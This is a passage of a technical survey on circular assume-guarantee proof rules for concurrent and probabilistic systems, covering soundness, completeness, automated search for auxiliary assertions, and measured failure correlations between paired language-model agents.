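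They prove that claim in layers. In a faster version of the stack, a thread whose compare-and-swap has failed tries to pair up with an opposite operation, so that one thread hands its item directly to the other. To find a partner, threads exchange identifiers through a shared array. The proof has three steps:

1. No thread changes the stack infinitely often, because an operation ends as soon as it succeeds in changing the stack.
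2. No thread exchanges identifiers infinitely often if no other thread changes the stack infinitely often.
3. Every operation finishes if no other thread does either of these things infinitely often.

The threads rely on each other circularly for safety, since each assumes that the others change shared memory only in certain listed ways. Their liveness guarantees are not circular, because each step uses only what earlier steps have established. Gotsman and colleagues warn that it would be unsound to skip step 1 and prove that no thread exchanges identifiers infinitely often by assuming the same of the other threads.

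All the lock-free algorithms that Gotsman and colleagues examined had layered proofs of this kind, and their tool could find such proofs automatically. This is evidence that the pattern is common, but it does not show that every lock-free algorithm has one.

Recent work uses explicit *obligations* instead of arrival times or layers. *Lilo* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a logic for proofs about threads that share memory. A thread that takes on an obligation, such as setting x to 1, receives a finite supply of *progress credits*. Until it fulfils the obligation, it must spend a credit each time it hands control back to the scheduler. It therefore can't postpone the action for ever, provided that the scheduler eventually gives every thread a turn.

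Another thread can rely on this promise while it waits for x in a loop. On each iteration, the proof can establish either that x has been set or that the promise is closer to fulfilment. If the waiting thread has its own obligation, it needs enough credits to last through the wait, so its supply of credits must be larger than the one that limits the wait. Two obligations cannot each have a larger supply than the other, so the proof of a deadlocked program would fail.

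Lilo can also handle threads that depend on each other forever. In one example, a thread repeatedly writes 1 to a shared variable, waits for the value to change and prints the new value. A second thread does the same with 2. Neither can continue until the other writes, and the program never ends. At each write, a thread makes a new promise to write again, which takes effect when the other thread next writes. Each round has its own obligation, so no obligation depends on itself, much as each instruction in the Tomasulo proof has its own arrival time. Lee and colleagues prove that the program behaves like one in which the first thread keeps printing 2 and the second keeps printing 1.

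The Coq proof assistant has checked the logic and its examples, including the faster stack described above. Lee and colleagues believe they give the first termination proof for this stack's operations that can be reused in other proofs without reasoning about the stack's implementation. Lilo can't yet specify functions whose blocking calls nest to a depth that varies between runs and has no fixed limit.

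Namakonov, Fasse and colleagues (2026), in *Lawyer*, also use obligations, but arrange them in an explicit order. A thread may wait for another only if all the other thread's obligations are lower in the order than its own, so no thread can wait for itself. Their logic supports more general specifications, including ones for functions that take any other function as input. They verified a lock separately from a program that uses it, and checked both proofs with a proof assistant. But Lawyer is for proving termination, so it is not aimed at programs that are meant to run for ever, like the two printing threads.

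## What the rules miss, and how missing assumptions are found

A sound rule proves only true conclusions, but it may not prove all of them. A rule is *complete* if it can prove every true conclusion of the kind it addresses. Namjoshi and Trefler showed that neither McMillan's rule nor the Abadi–Lamport rule is complete. Their counterexamples have only a few variables each, which suggested to them that the same gaps could arise in real systems.

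### Four tokens in a circle

Two processes pass four tokens round in a circle. Each process has a left hand and a right hand, and the variable for a hand is 1 if the hand holds a token. X1 controls l1 and r1, and X2 controls l2 and r2. At every step, each process moves the token in its left hand to its right hand and takes a new one from the other process's right hand:

| Variable | Controlled by | Starts at | Next value |
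|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | X1 | 1 | the present value of r2 |
| r1 | X1 | 1 | the present value of l1 |
| l2 | X2 | 1 | the present value of r1 |
| r2 | X2 | 1 | the present value of l2 |

All four hands start full and stay full, so "l1 and l2 are always 1" is true of the two processes together.

To prove this with McMillan's rule, a user lists two properties, "l1 is 1" and "l2 is 1", and puts them in an order. One of them has nothing below it. Suppose it is "l1 is 1". The proof about l1 then has no same-time assumptions, so it can use only the fact that l1 and l2 were 1 at all earlier steps. But X1 takes the value of l1 from r2, and neither property mentions r2. On its own, X1 therefore allows this behaviour:

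| | step 0 | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| l2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At step 0, l1 and l2 are both 1, but at step 1, l1 is 0, so the check fails. If "l2 is 1" is the lowest property instead, the check on X2 fails in the same way, with r1 at 0.

The proof lacks the facts that r1 and r2 are always 1. If the user adds these two properties to the list, the value of each hand at step n follows from the value of another hand at step n − 1. The rule then proves all four properties together, and the original claim follows. The two additions are *auxiliary assertions*, extra properties proved only to make the induction work. Ordinary proofs by induction often need them too. To show that p always holds, one may have to prove "p and h" for some h, because p alone does not constrain the present state enough to establish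 p at the next step.

### Making auxiliary assertions part of the rule

McMillan's rule proves whatever properties the user lists, but it has no place for assertions outside the goal. Namjoshi and Trefler's own rule, C3, has one. Suppose the goal is that g1 and g2 always hold, where g1 concerns X1 and g2 concerns X2. The engineer chooses two auxiliary assertions, h1 and h2, and proves two premises:

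- X1 guarantees that "h2 and g2" constrains "h1, and also g1 if h2".
- X2 guarantees that "h1 and g1" constrains "h2, and also g2 if h1".

Under the first premise, the proof for X1 at step n may assume that h2 and g2 held at all earlier steps. It must establish h1 at step n without further assumptions. To establish g1, it may also assume h2 at step n.

The same-time assumption does not create a circle, because the two auxiliary assertions, h1 and h2, are proved first within each step. Suppose all four properties held at every step before n. The premises then give h1 and h2 at step n. Using h2, the first premise gives g1, and using h1, the second gives g2. The argument also works at step 0, which has no earlier steps.

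For the tokens, g1 is "l1 is 1", g2 is "l2 is 1", h1 is "r1 is 1" and h2 is "r2 is 1". The check on X1 assumes that r2 and l2 were 1 at all steps before n. Then l1 is 1 at step n, because it takes the value that r2 had at step n − 1. r1 is also 1 at step n, because it takes the value that l1 had at step n − 1, and l1 was 1 then, either because it started at 1 or because it had copied r2. Both l1 and r1 start at 1, so the premise holds at step 0 too. The check on X2 is the same with the indices 1 and 2 swapped.

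If h1 and h2 are both "true", C3 becomes McMillan's rule for two components with delayed assumptions. Namjoshi and Trefler state that existing proofs, including the one for Tomasulo's algorithm, carry over unchanged. They also give a version for any number of components, with one auxiliary assertion per component.

C3 is complete, meaning that suitable assertions exist whenever the conclusion is true. They need to mention only the *interface*, the variables that both components use, as long as any assumption about the outside environment also mentions only those variables. In the token example, the interface is r1 and r2. This result gives some support to the common belief that separate proofs are easier than checking the whole system, when the components share few variables and use them simply.

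However, the assertions used with a complete rule can still be complicated. To prove that h1 exists, Namjoshi and Trefler let it describe everything X1 can do at the interface, and this description could be nearly as complicated as X1. The one-way chain rule is complete for a similar reason. The property that links its two premises can be a full description of X1, but checking X2 under that assumption then amounts to checking the whole system. Namjoshi and Trefler think completeness proofs for this kind of reasoning are inherently trivial in this way.

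### A liveness gap in the Abadi–Lamport rule

The Abadi–Lamport rule already lets the engineer choose assumptions, but it restricts them to what follows from the safety parts of the guarantees. Namjoshi and Trefler's second counterexample concerns the Decomposition Theorem, and uses two processes:

- X1 repeatedly copies y into x.
- X2 repeatedly sets y to 1. In between it may reset y to 0, but only while x is 1.

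The goal is that x and y each equal 1 infinitely often. The two processes together meet it because X2 keeps returning y to 1, and y then stays at 1 until X1 has copied it.

The theorem cannot prove it. No finite history violates either guarantee, so both closures are "true". Each component's assumption must follow from these closures, so both assumptions must be "true" as well. X1 then has to make x equal 1 infinitely often in every environment, which it can't do when y is always 0.

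X1 relies on X2 for liveness here, but X2 sets y to 1 whatever X1 does, so the dependency runs in only one direction. The Composition Theorem can handle such a case, but the Decomposition Theorem fails because it checks each component's full guarantee separately.

Abadi and Lamport described the Decomposition Theorem as complete. It is complete if the engineer may treat the whole system as a single component with no assumptions, but then there is no decomposition. The counterexample shows that the theorem is incomplete once the engineer has fixed the two components and their goals.

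C3 allows liveness in auxiliary assertions, so h2 can supply what X1 needs. Namjoshi and Trefler choose "y equals 1 infinitely often", which is enough if X1 copies y at every step. If X1 can pause, y might drop back to 0 before each copy, so h2 should also include the condition that once y is 1, it stays 1 until x is 1. X2 guarantees both conditions.

This example also shows why C3 has the condition "g1 if h2" instead of g1. At step 0, X1 can guarantee that x will equal 1 infinitely often only if h2 is true at that step, because the guarantee depends on what X2 does later.

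### Turning circular proofs into one-way proofs

Namjoshi and Trefler also asked whether circular rules can prove anything that one-way rules cannot. For properties in linear temporal logic they can't, because a proof of either kind can be rewritten as a proof of the other.

To turn a C3 proof into a one-way proof, let the linking property h be the whole of what X1 guarantees in the first premise. For the tokens, h is:

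"At each step, if r2 and l2 were 1 at all earlier steps, then r1 is 1, and l1 is 1 if r2 is."

X1 guarantees h without assuming anything about X2, because the condition about r2 and l2 is now part of h. Assuming h, X2 guarantees that l1 and l2 are always 1. The proof of this second premise combines h with X2's behavior and proceeds step by step from step 0. The induction over time is therefore now done in the check on X2 instead of in the proof of the rule. Abd Elkader (2016) observes in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that the rewritten proof avoids the circle but still depends on the "constrains" operator.

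Conversely, a one-way proof can be put in circular form. Suppose the proof shows that X1 guarantees h and that X2 guarantees g assuming h. The engineer can set g1 and h2 to "true", let h1 say that h has been true at some step so far, and let g2 say the same of g. C3 requires these properties at every step, including step 0, so together they amount to the original claims about the whole behaviour. X1 still relies on nothing that X2 does.

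Circular rules therefore do not let engineers prove more facts, but the assertions they use may be simpler or easier to find. The linking property for the tokens is already harder to read than "r1 is 1" and "r2 is 1", although it contains the same information.

### Why no circular rule can have every virtue

Maier proved a more general limit, which applies to any rule that adds a side condition to circular premises. The theorem concerns soundness and two other properties that a rule might have:

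- The rule is *complete*, in Maier's sense, if the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are. Such a rule never refuses a case in which circular reasoning would have given the right answer.
- It is *compositional* if neither the premises nor the side condition require examining the two components together. The side condition may combine several tests, but each test may look at only one component.

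No circular rule has all three properties, provided that the model allows enough different components. Ordinary models of behaviours do.

A family of simple components shows the reason. For each number n, let Kn allow exactly two behaviours. In one, x is always 0. In the other, x is 1 at step n and 0 at every other step. Let P be the property "x is always 0". For any pair of these components, let P be the assumption and the guarantee of each. The naive premises are then true, as in Maier's example of a property that supports itself.

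Some pairs satisfy P when composed, and others do not:

| First component | Second component | Behaviours of the composition | Is x always 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | K5 | x is always 0 | yes |
| K5 | K3 | x is always 0 | yes |
| K3 | K3 | x is always 0, or x is 1 at step 3 only | no |

A complete rule has to accept every pair of different components in this family, and a sound rule has to reject every pair of identical ones. The premises don't distinguish these cases, so the side condition must determine whether the two components are the same. A compositional rule has to do this by testing each component separately.

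Suppose the side condition consists of three yes-or-no tests on the first component. There are eight possible sets of results, so at least two of the nine components K1 to K9 must have the same results, say K2 and K7. Now let K7 be the second component. The side condition must accept K2 paired with K7 and reject K7 paired with K7, which is impossible because its tests give the same results for both pairs. The same argument works for any larger number of tests if we consider more components, so no finite number of tests is enough.

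Existing sound rules can therefore miss the pair K3 and K5. With P as the only property, McMillan's rule fails for this pair because K3 alone can set x to 1 at step 3 after x was 0 at every earlier step. The rule for Moore machines does not apply because both components control x. Maier shows that the theorem covers both rules.

A rule can be sound and complete if it gives up compositionality. In a trivial example, the side condition is the conclusion, which the engineer would have to prove by examining the whole system. Maier's general framework, which requires that two guarantees not block each other, also contains a sound and complete rule that is not compositional. Maier suggests that the choice between complete and compositional rules should depend on how they will be used. State explosion is the main problem in model checking, so model checkers need compositional rules, even incomplete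 ones. People who write proofs by hand might prefer a complete rule, but Maier knew of no data on how such rules perform in practice.

### Two meanings of "complete"

C3 is sound, and its premises can be checked one component at a time. Namjoshi and Trefler proved that it is also complete. This is consistent with Maier's theorem because the two papers define completeness differently.

Under Maier's definition of completeness, the properties are fixed and the rule must accept every case in which the conclusion is true. This suits an engineer who already has certain proofs and wants to know what follows from them. Under Namjoshi and Trefler's definition, which Maier calls *backward completeness*, a rule is complete if, whenever the conclusion is true, some choice of auxiliary assertions makes the premises true. An engineer who starts from the conclusion and looks for a proof would use this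 definition.

The difference shows in the case of K3 and K5. Let g1 and g2 both be "x is 0", and choose these auxiliary assertions:

- h1: x is 0, except possibly at step 3.
- h2: x is 0, except possibly at step 5.

K3 always satisfies h1. It could break g1 only at step 3, but x is 0 at that step if h2 holds, so K3 also satisfies "g1 if h2". The same check works for K5, and x is therefore always 0 by C3. If both components are K3, the strongest true assertion about each is that x is 0 except possibly at step 3. Neither assertion helps at step 3, so the proof correctly fails.

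The assertions succeed where a fixed list of questions fails because the engineer writes them for the particular components, and h1 can include any amount of information about the first component. Maier's theorem implies that any sound and compositional circular rule must use auxiliary assertions to be complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense. The engineer does not have to analyze the combined system, but has to search for the assertions instead.

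### Finding the assertions by trial and correction

Programs can do some of this searching. From 2003, several tools found assumptions for one-way rules with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine through queries and repeated corrections. Circular rules are harder to automate because they need two assertions that depend on each other. Abd Elkader presents an algorithm that constructs both, and believes it was the first to fully automate circular reasoning.

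The algorithm deals with safety properties of components that communicate through shared *actions*, such as sending a message. A *trace* is a finite sequence of actions. Two components perform their shared actions together and their other actions independently. The rule, called CIRC-AG, has three premises:

1. X1 keeps to g1 for at least one action longer than g2 holds.
2. X2 keeps to g2 for at least one action longer than g1 holds.
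3. Any trace that g1 and g2 both allow satisfies the goal P.

The conclusion is that X1 || X2 satisfies P, and g1 and g2 are auxiliary assertions used to prove it. The first two premises establish by induction that the composed system keeps to both assertions, and the third shows that this is enough for P to hold. The rule is complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense because g1 and g2 can always describe everything the components do with the relevant actions.

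The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It finds the smallest pair of state machines, g1 and g2, that meets all the constraints collected so far. It does this with a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.
2. It checks the three premises for this pair. If they all hold, it has proved P.
3. If a premise fails, the check produces a trace as a counterexample. The algorithm tests whether both components could really produce this trace, and whether it violates P. If so, the system has a genuine fault, and the algorithm reports it.
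4. Otherwise the fault lies in the candidate assertions. The algorithm adds a constraint that prevents the same counterexample from occurring again, and returns to step 1.

The constraints often allow more than one repair. Suppose premise 1 fails because X1 can perform an action that g1 forbids, after a trace that g2 allows. The algorithm can extend g1 to allow the action or restrict g2 to forbid the earlier trace. If premise 3 fails, it must remove the offending trace from g1 or from g2. Choosing a repair immediately could make later constraints impossible to satisfy, so the algorithm records the alternatives and uses the SAT solver to find a combination that satisfies all the constraints.

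Abd Elkader illustrates this with two components, In and Out. In reads a value, sends it to Out and waits for an acknowledgement. Out outputs the value and acknowledges it. The goal is for "send" and "ack" to alternate, starting with "send". Each component alone can violate this, because In would accept an acknowledgement it was not waiting for, and Out would accept a second value before acknowledging the first.

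At the sixth attempt, the candidate g1 allowed every trace, and g2 required strict alternation. The second premise failed, because Out can accept two sends in a row. In never sends twice without an acknowledgement, so the fault was not genuine. The new constraint required g1 to forbid the first send, or else required g2 to allow two sends in a row and g1 to forbid them. No pair with three states in total met all the constraints, so the solver moved on to four and found this pair:

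| Assertion | What it requires | Example of a trace it allows although P forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| g1, about In | two sends never occur without an acknowledgement between them | send, ack, ack |
| g2, about Out | the first, third, fifth and every later odd-numbered action is a send | send, send |

Neither assertion alone implies the goal, but together they allow only alternating traces. All three premises hold, so the algorithm stops at the seventh attempt.

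The search always ends, with either a proof or a genuine fault. No constraint excludes a pair that would satisfy the premises, and the algorithm tries smaller pairs first. If P is true, the final pair therefore has the fewest total states of any pair of deterministic machines that would work. In the worst case, this total is still exponentially larger than the number of states in the components.

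### How well the search works

Abd Elkader compared the algorithm with an established tool that uses L* and a one-way rule. The comparison covered 14 versions of four systems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. These are the results for the largest version of each system:

| System | States in X1 and X2 | Circular rule: states in g1 and g2 | Circular rule: time | One-way rule: states in the assumption | One-way rule: time |
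|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, 5 customers | 117,649 and 3,447 | 3 and 3 | 309 s | over 207 | over 1,800 s |
| Chiron user interface, 5 event handlers | 1,905 and 129,228 | 2 and 2 | 34 s | 122 | 33 s |
| Client–server, 9 clients | 19,683 and 100 | 10 and 2 | 250 s | 2,816 | 725 s |
| NASA rover, 4 users | 10,625 and 129 | 9 and 2 | 1,221 s | over 1,210 | over 1,800 s |

The circular rule needed smaller assertions in all 14 cases, and the algorithm was faster in ten. According to Abd Elkader, the assertions are smaller because they have less to cover. The assumption in the one-way rule must allow everything X2 could do in any environment, whereas g2 in the circular rule only has to allow what X2 does while X1 keeps to g1. For example, g2 does not have to cover Out's behaviour after a second send, because g1 has already failed by then.

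The comparison changes both the rule and the search method, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The circular algorithm looks for the smallest possible assertions, while L* does not. Earlier researchers had used a SAT solver to find minimal assumptions for the one-way rule, and a comparison with their method would have separated the two effects. The circular rule may also have been at a disadvantage, because Abd Elkader divided each system into the two components that had worked best for the learning tool. In the largest Chiron case, one of the circular checks explored 258,456 states, while the largest one-way check explored 138,537.

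Small assertions can also take a long time to find. For the NASA rover, the running time rose from 4 seconds with two users to 35 with three and 1,221 with four. The final assertions for four users had only 11 states in total, and no check explored more than about 7,100 states, so most of the time probably went into searching for candidate assertions. The algorithm handles only two components, and Abd Elkader left extending it to more for future work.

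### Assertions for any number of participants

The algorithm for CIRC-AG explores a finite number of states, so it can verify a protocol with four users but not with every possible number of users. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) address protocols with any number of users by looking for formulas instead of state machines. Their method applies to specifications written in TLA+, a language based on Lamport's Temporal Logic of Actions.

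An *inductive invariant* is a formula that is true in every initial state, that every step of the system preserves, and that implies the desired safety property. For the tokens, "all four hands are full" is an inductive invariant, while "l1 and l2 are 1" is not. Inductive invariants for real protocols can be very long, mainly, according to Dardik and Kang, because every step of the entire system must preserve them. They therefore look for a *local* inductive invariant for each component, which only that component's steps must preserve, under an assumption about the rest of the system.

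The main example is a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. Each database has a resource manager, and a single transaction manager coordinates them. A resource manager that is ready to commit reports that it has prepared. If all of them have prepared, the transaction manager tells them to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to abort. A resource manager may also abort on its own, but only before it has prepared. The goal is that no resource manager commits while another aborts.

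The resource managers can't guarantee this alone, because the transaction manager might give them contradictory instructions. Their proof assumes two facts:

- If the transaction manager has told anyone to commit, every resource manager has prepared.
- If it has told anyone to abort, it has told no one to commit.

Suppose that one resource manager has committed and another has aborted. The one that aborted had prepared, by the first fact, so it can't have aborted by itself and must have received an instruction to abort. Then no resource manager received an instruction to commit, by the second fact, which contradicts the supposition. This argument works for any number of resource managers.

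The two facts are auxiliary assertions about the interface. The components in this model share actions but no variables, so the assertions refer to which actions have already occurred. The method translates them into formulas by adding variables that record, for instance, whether a particular resource manager has ever prepared. Existing tools can then search for each component's local invariant separately and in parallel. Dardik and Kang prove that the conjunction of the local invariants is an inductive invariant for the whole system with the variables added.

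Messages travel in both directions, but the proof needs assumptions in only one. The transaction manager guarantees the two facts without any assumption, because it keeps its own list of who has prepared and never changes its decision. The resource managers then rely on these facts. Dardik and Kang give only rules of this form and leave circular composition to future work.

Dardik and Kang tested the method on the full two-phase commit protocol and on a protocol that the database company MongoDB uses to keep copies of data consistent. They report that no existing automatic technique could find an inductive invariant for the MongoDB protocol. Their method found one, but only semi-automatically.

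## Guarantees that hold only with some probability

The rules described so far require each component to always satisfy its guarantee, as long as the others have satisfied theirs. Many components cannot do this. For example, a radio link loses some messages, and a program built on a language model gets some answers wrong. Induction over time still works for such components, but its conclusion holds only with a probability that shrinks with every step.

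### Induction when each step can fail

Take two components with safety guarantees P1 and P2, and suppose that both guarantees hold at step 0. The delayed premises now become:

- After any history in which both guarantees have held, X1 breaks P1 at the next step with probability at most e.
- After any such history, X2 breaks P2 at the next step with probability at most e.

The bound that follows is a calculation made here, not a result from the literature. After any history in which both guarantees have held, the chance that at least one fails at the next step is at most e + e. Both therefore survive that step with probability at least 1 − 2e. The chance of surviving two steps is the chance of surviving the first, multiplied by the chance of surviving the second given that the first went well. This is at least (1 − 2e)². By induction, both guarantees survive T further steps with probability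 at least:

(1 − 2e)^T

The argument holds whether or not failures are independent. Adding the two failure probabilities counts any joint failure twice, which can only make the bound more conservative. The multiplication is valid because each factor is a probability conditional on the earlier steps.

| e | 100 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
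| 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For any fixed e above 0, the bound approaches 0 as T grows, so it cannot show that a guarantee always holds. With k components, the bound becomes (1 − ke)^T, so it also weakens as k grows. For ten components with e = 0.001, it is only 0.37 after 100 steps.

Without further information, no better bound is possible. If each component fails with probability exactly e at each step and they never fail at the same step, the chance of surviving T steps is exactly (1 − 2e)^T. If they always fail together, the chance rises to (1 − e)^T, because the system needs both components and simultaneous failures leave fewer steps at which either one fails. For e = 0.001 and 500 steps, the chance is 0.37 in the first case and 0.61 in the second.

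The delay between components is still necessary. Suppose c and d are equal at every instant, and a fair coin toss at each step determines whether both jump from 0 to 1. If d is 0 at a step, so is c, and vice versa, so each component has probability 0 of breaking its guarantee at a step where the other keeps its own. Yet the probability that both guarantees hold for ten steps is below 0.001. The premises above exclude this case because they let each component rely only on earlier steps.

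### Why an average error rate is not enough

The bound e must hold after every history in which both guarantees have held, however unusual. An error rate from a test set is an average over the test cases, so it can be very different from e.

Suppose a component handles 999 of 1,000 test messages correctly but always fails on the one with an empty field, so its average error rate is 0.001. If its partner never breaks its own guarantee but sends an empty field within the first 20 steps of every run, the component fails in every run, and the true probability of surviving 20 steps is 0. Using 0.001 as e for both components would wrongly give a probability of at least 0.96.

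This mistake is easy to make when two components rely on each other, because each receives its inputs from the other, and the test set may contain few of the situations they create together. One remedy is to strengthen the partner's guarantee so that it also rules out empty fields. Like an auxiliary assertion, the stronger guarantee excludes the histories after which the first component is unreliable.

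A weaker premise would also support the calculation. It concerns the average failure probability at each step, taken over the histories that the connected components produce in which no guarantee has yet failed. But this average depends on both components, so testing one alone cannot establish it. Measuring it requires running the whole system, which separate proofs were meant to avoid.

### The circular rule for probabilistic automata

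*Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) puts probabilities into the assumptions and guarantees themselves. Its components are *probabilistic automata*, state machines in which each transition leads to a randomly chosen next state. Several transitions may be available in the same state, and the model assigns no probabilities to the choice between them. An *adversary* is a rule for making that choice, and it may depend on the history so far.

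A typical guarantee is that, under every adversary, the probability that a warning comes before any shutdown is at least 0.8. The statement ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ now means that every adversary of M that satisfies A also satisfies G. To check it, a program searches for an adversary that satisfies A but not G. Kwiatkowska and colleagues do this with linear programming and report verifying some systems that were too large for conventional probabilistic methods.

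Here A and G concern the probabilities of all the behaviours under one adversary, whereas in the earlier rules each behaviour either satisfied or violated them. A single behaviour can't violate a property such as "with probability at least 0.8", so there is no first step at which it does so, and the first-violation argument doesn't apply.

Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, illustrate the one-way rule with a sender, a channel and a receiver:

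- The sender faces a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If so, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If so, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

The message therefore arrives with probability at least 0.7. This is already the overall bound, so there is no need to multiply the three figures. The check on the receiver must establish this bound for every adversary under which the channel broadcasts with probability at least 0.8.

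Mertens and colleagues also restate the 2013 paper's circular rule. For safety properties, it has three premises:

1. M1 guarantees A2 assuming A1.
2. M2 guarantees G assuming A2.
3. M2 guarantees A1, with no assumption.

The conclusion is that M1 || M2 guarantees G. For example, let M1 be a client and M2 a server (the probabilities here are invented). The server avoids sending a false "ready" signal with probability at least 0.99, whatever the client does (A1). If A1 holds, the client avoids sending a malformed request with probability at least 0.95 (A2). If A2 holds, the server keeps its data intact with probability at least 0.9 (G).

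The third premise keeps the proof from being circular. M2 establishes A1 by itself, M1 uses A1 to establish A2, and M2 then uses A2 to establish G. The components rely on each other, but each property depends only on those established before it. The name is still reasonable, since Kwiatkowska and colleagues call a rule circular if it uses assumptions about all the components. But the rule does not extend McMillan's or Abadi and Lamport's kind of mutual reliance to probabilistic guarantees.

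The rule would be unsound if M2 could assume A2 in the third premise, because one property could then serve as A1, A2 and G and be used to justify itself, as in Maier's example.

The soundness proof starts with an adversary for the whole system and works out how that adversary makes each component behave. Under this *projection*, a component's next action has the same probability, given the component's own history, as it has in the whole system. Mertens and colleagues prove that a property then has the same probability in the component as in the whole system. Anything proved about one component under every adversary therefore also holds in the whole system, and A1, A2 and G follow in that order.

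Projection can leave a component stuck, because its partner may never join a shared action. The safety rule therefore has to cover adversaries that stop early. A second version covers liveness and the expected use of resources such as energy, but it applies only to adversaries under which every component keeps acting.

The 2025 paper also allows unknown probabilities, such as the rate at which a channel loses messages. Each premise may hold for a different range of values, and the conclusion holds where all the ranges overlap. This overlap can leave out values for which the guarantee also holds. In one example with the one-way rule, the proof covers values of a parameter p up to 0.1, but the guarantee holds up to 0.25.

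In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) consider probabilities that may vary during a run. At each step, an imaginary player called *nature* picks the probabilities from a permitted set. Sound rules exist if nature may take the history into account and the sets are convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted choices is also permitted. They show that the rules do not carry over directly to non-convex sets, or to a nature that must fix its choices for the whole run.

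The step-by-step bound also holds when failure probabilities depend on the history, as long as they stay below e. Unlike the circular rule for automata, it lets both components rely on each other throughout the run.

### What happens when reliabilities are multiplied

Engineers often estimate a system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts. If two components each work 90% of the time, this gives 81% for a system that needs both. The calculation is correct if failures are independent, but components may share weaknesses that make their failures dependent.

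In the preprint *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the independence assumption on pairs of language-model agents. They registered their hypotheses and main analysis before running 18,000 tasks in three groups of 6,000. In each task, one agent handled a retail or financial problem, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and then handed over to a second agent. Ordinary code checked whether each agent had met its requirements.

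The first agent always used the model mistral-small-24b. The second used the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (ministral-8b), or a model from a different vendor (gemma-3-12b-it):

| | Same model | Different model, same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent failed | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent failed | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both would fail if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
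| Both failed | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both failed, out of tasks where either failed | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |

In the same-model group, at least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of these, or 90.0%. The second agent failed on 92% of the tasks where the first had failed, but on only 1.4% of the others.

Some of this could come from the handover, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found similar overlaps between agents that never saw each other's output. In one such arrangement, two agents using the same model had an overlap of 83–85%.

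The overlap was 79.4% even between models from different vendors, so a shared model can't fully explain it either. Tasks that are hard for every model would also make agents fail together.

### Which way the error goes

Multiplying gives misleading figures in both directions. These are the results for the same-model group:

| | Multiplying gives | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
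| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

The two errors are the same size because the chance that both agents succeed equals 1, minus their two failure rates, plus the chance that both fail. If the failure rates are fixed, any increase in the chance that both fail raises the chance that both succeed by the same amount.

When two agents' failures tend to coincide, multiplying their success probabilities understates the reliability of a system that needs both, so the product is a safe but loose lower bound. If either agent's success is enough, as when one is supposed to catch the other's mistakes, multiplying their failure probabilities understates the system's chance of failure. In this group, it would have understated that chance by a factor of about 2.5. The preprint proves both results, but some of its discussion wrongly calls the product of success probabilities unsafe for systems that need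 every component.

For a system that needs both components, the product of their reliabilities can be higher than the actual chance of success. If two components each succeed on 90% of tasks but fail on different ones, both succeed on only 80%, which is less than the 81% that multiplying gives. When nothing is known about how failures are related, the chance that both succeed can be as low as the sum of their reliabilities minus 1. The step-by-step bound uses this worst case, since (1 − e) + (1 − e) − 1 = 1 − 2e, so it holds even when failures are correlated.

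They matter much more when one component checks another. Suppose a system goes wrong only if both components fail at the same step, and each does so with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, the chance of a joint failure is one in a million per step, and the system survives 500 steps with probability 0.9995. Without independence, the second component may add no protection, because both could always fail at the same steps. The chance of a joint failure could then be as high as 0.001 per step, which lowers the bound on survival over 500 steps to 0.61.

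The 90% overlap may not apply to components that fail so rarely. In another group of 1,901 tasks, the first agent used a stronger model, grok-4.5, and failed on only 1.7%. The second failed on 5.9%, and the overlap was 29%. However, both agents failed on 33 tasks, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

### How far the measurements go

Bhardwaj and colleagues expected failures to be most strongly associated when the agents shared a model, less so when they shared only a vendor, and least when they shared neither. Sharing a model increased the association in all three arrangements of agents they tested. The predicted difference between sharing only a vendor and sharing neither did not appear consistently.

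The table even shows less overlap within the same vendor than between different vendors. The smaller same-vendor model failed alone on 757 tasks, which lowers the overlap even if the failures are just as closely related. This difference disappeared when Bhardwaj and colleagues used the odds ratio, which is less sensitive to differences in failure rates. They acknowledge that they chose to emphasise that measure after seeing the data, but the difference between the same-model and different-vendor groups also held up in their preregistered test.

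Changing the model also changed the level of ability, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. It covered only two kinds of work, and the same people wrote the agents' requirements and the scoring code. The exact percentages may therefore not transfer to other systems, but the result is strong evidence against assuming independence by default.

Instead of multiplying, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often agents succeed together. Their method finds the lowest overall success rate consistent with the measurements, after allowing for sampling error. They applied it to 717 tasks, each attempted by four agents using the same model. Results for single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 25%, and adding results for groups of three raised it to 41%. All four agents succeeded together on 53% of the tasks.

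They advise against relying on a fitted model of the correlations instead. In a simulation, they chose a case where the fitted model was wrong but agreed with all the results for single components and pairs. Its supposed 95% lower bounds were correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks but only 1% with 2,000, because more data tightened the bounds without correcting the model's error.

The measured lower bound applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents used in the measurement. It is also an average over tasks, so it does not give the value of e.

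## Whether language-model agents meet the conditions

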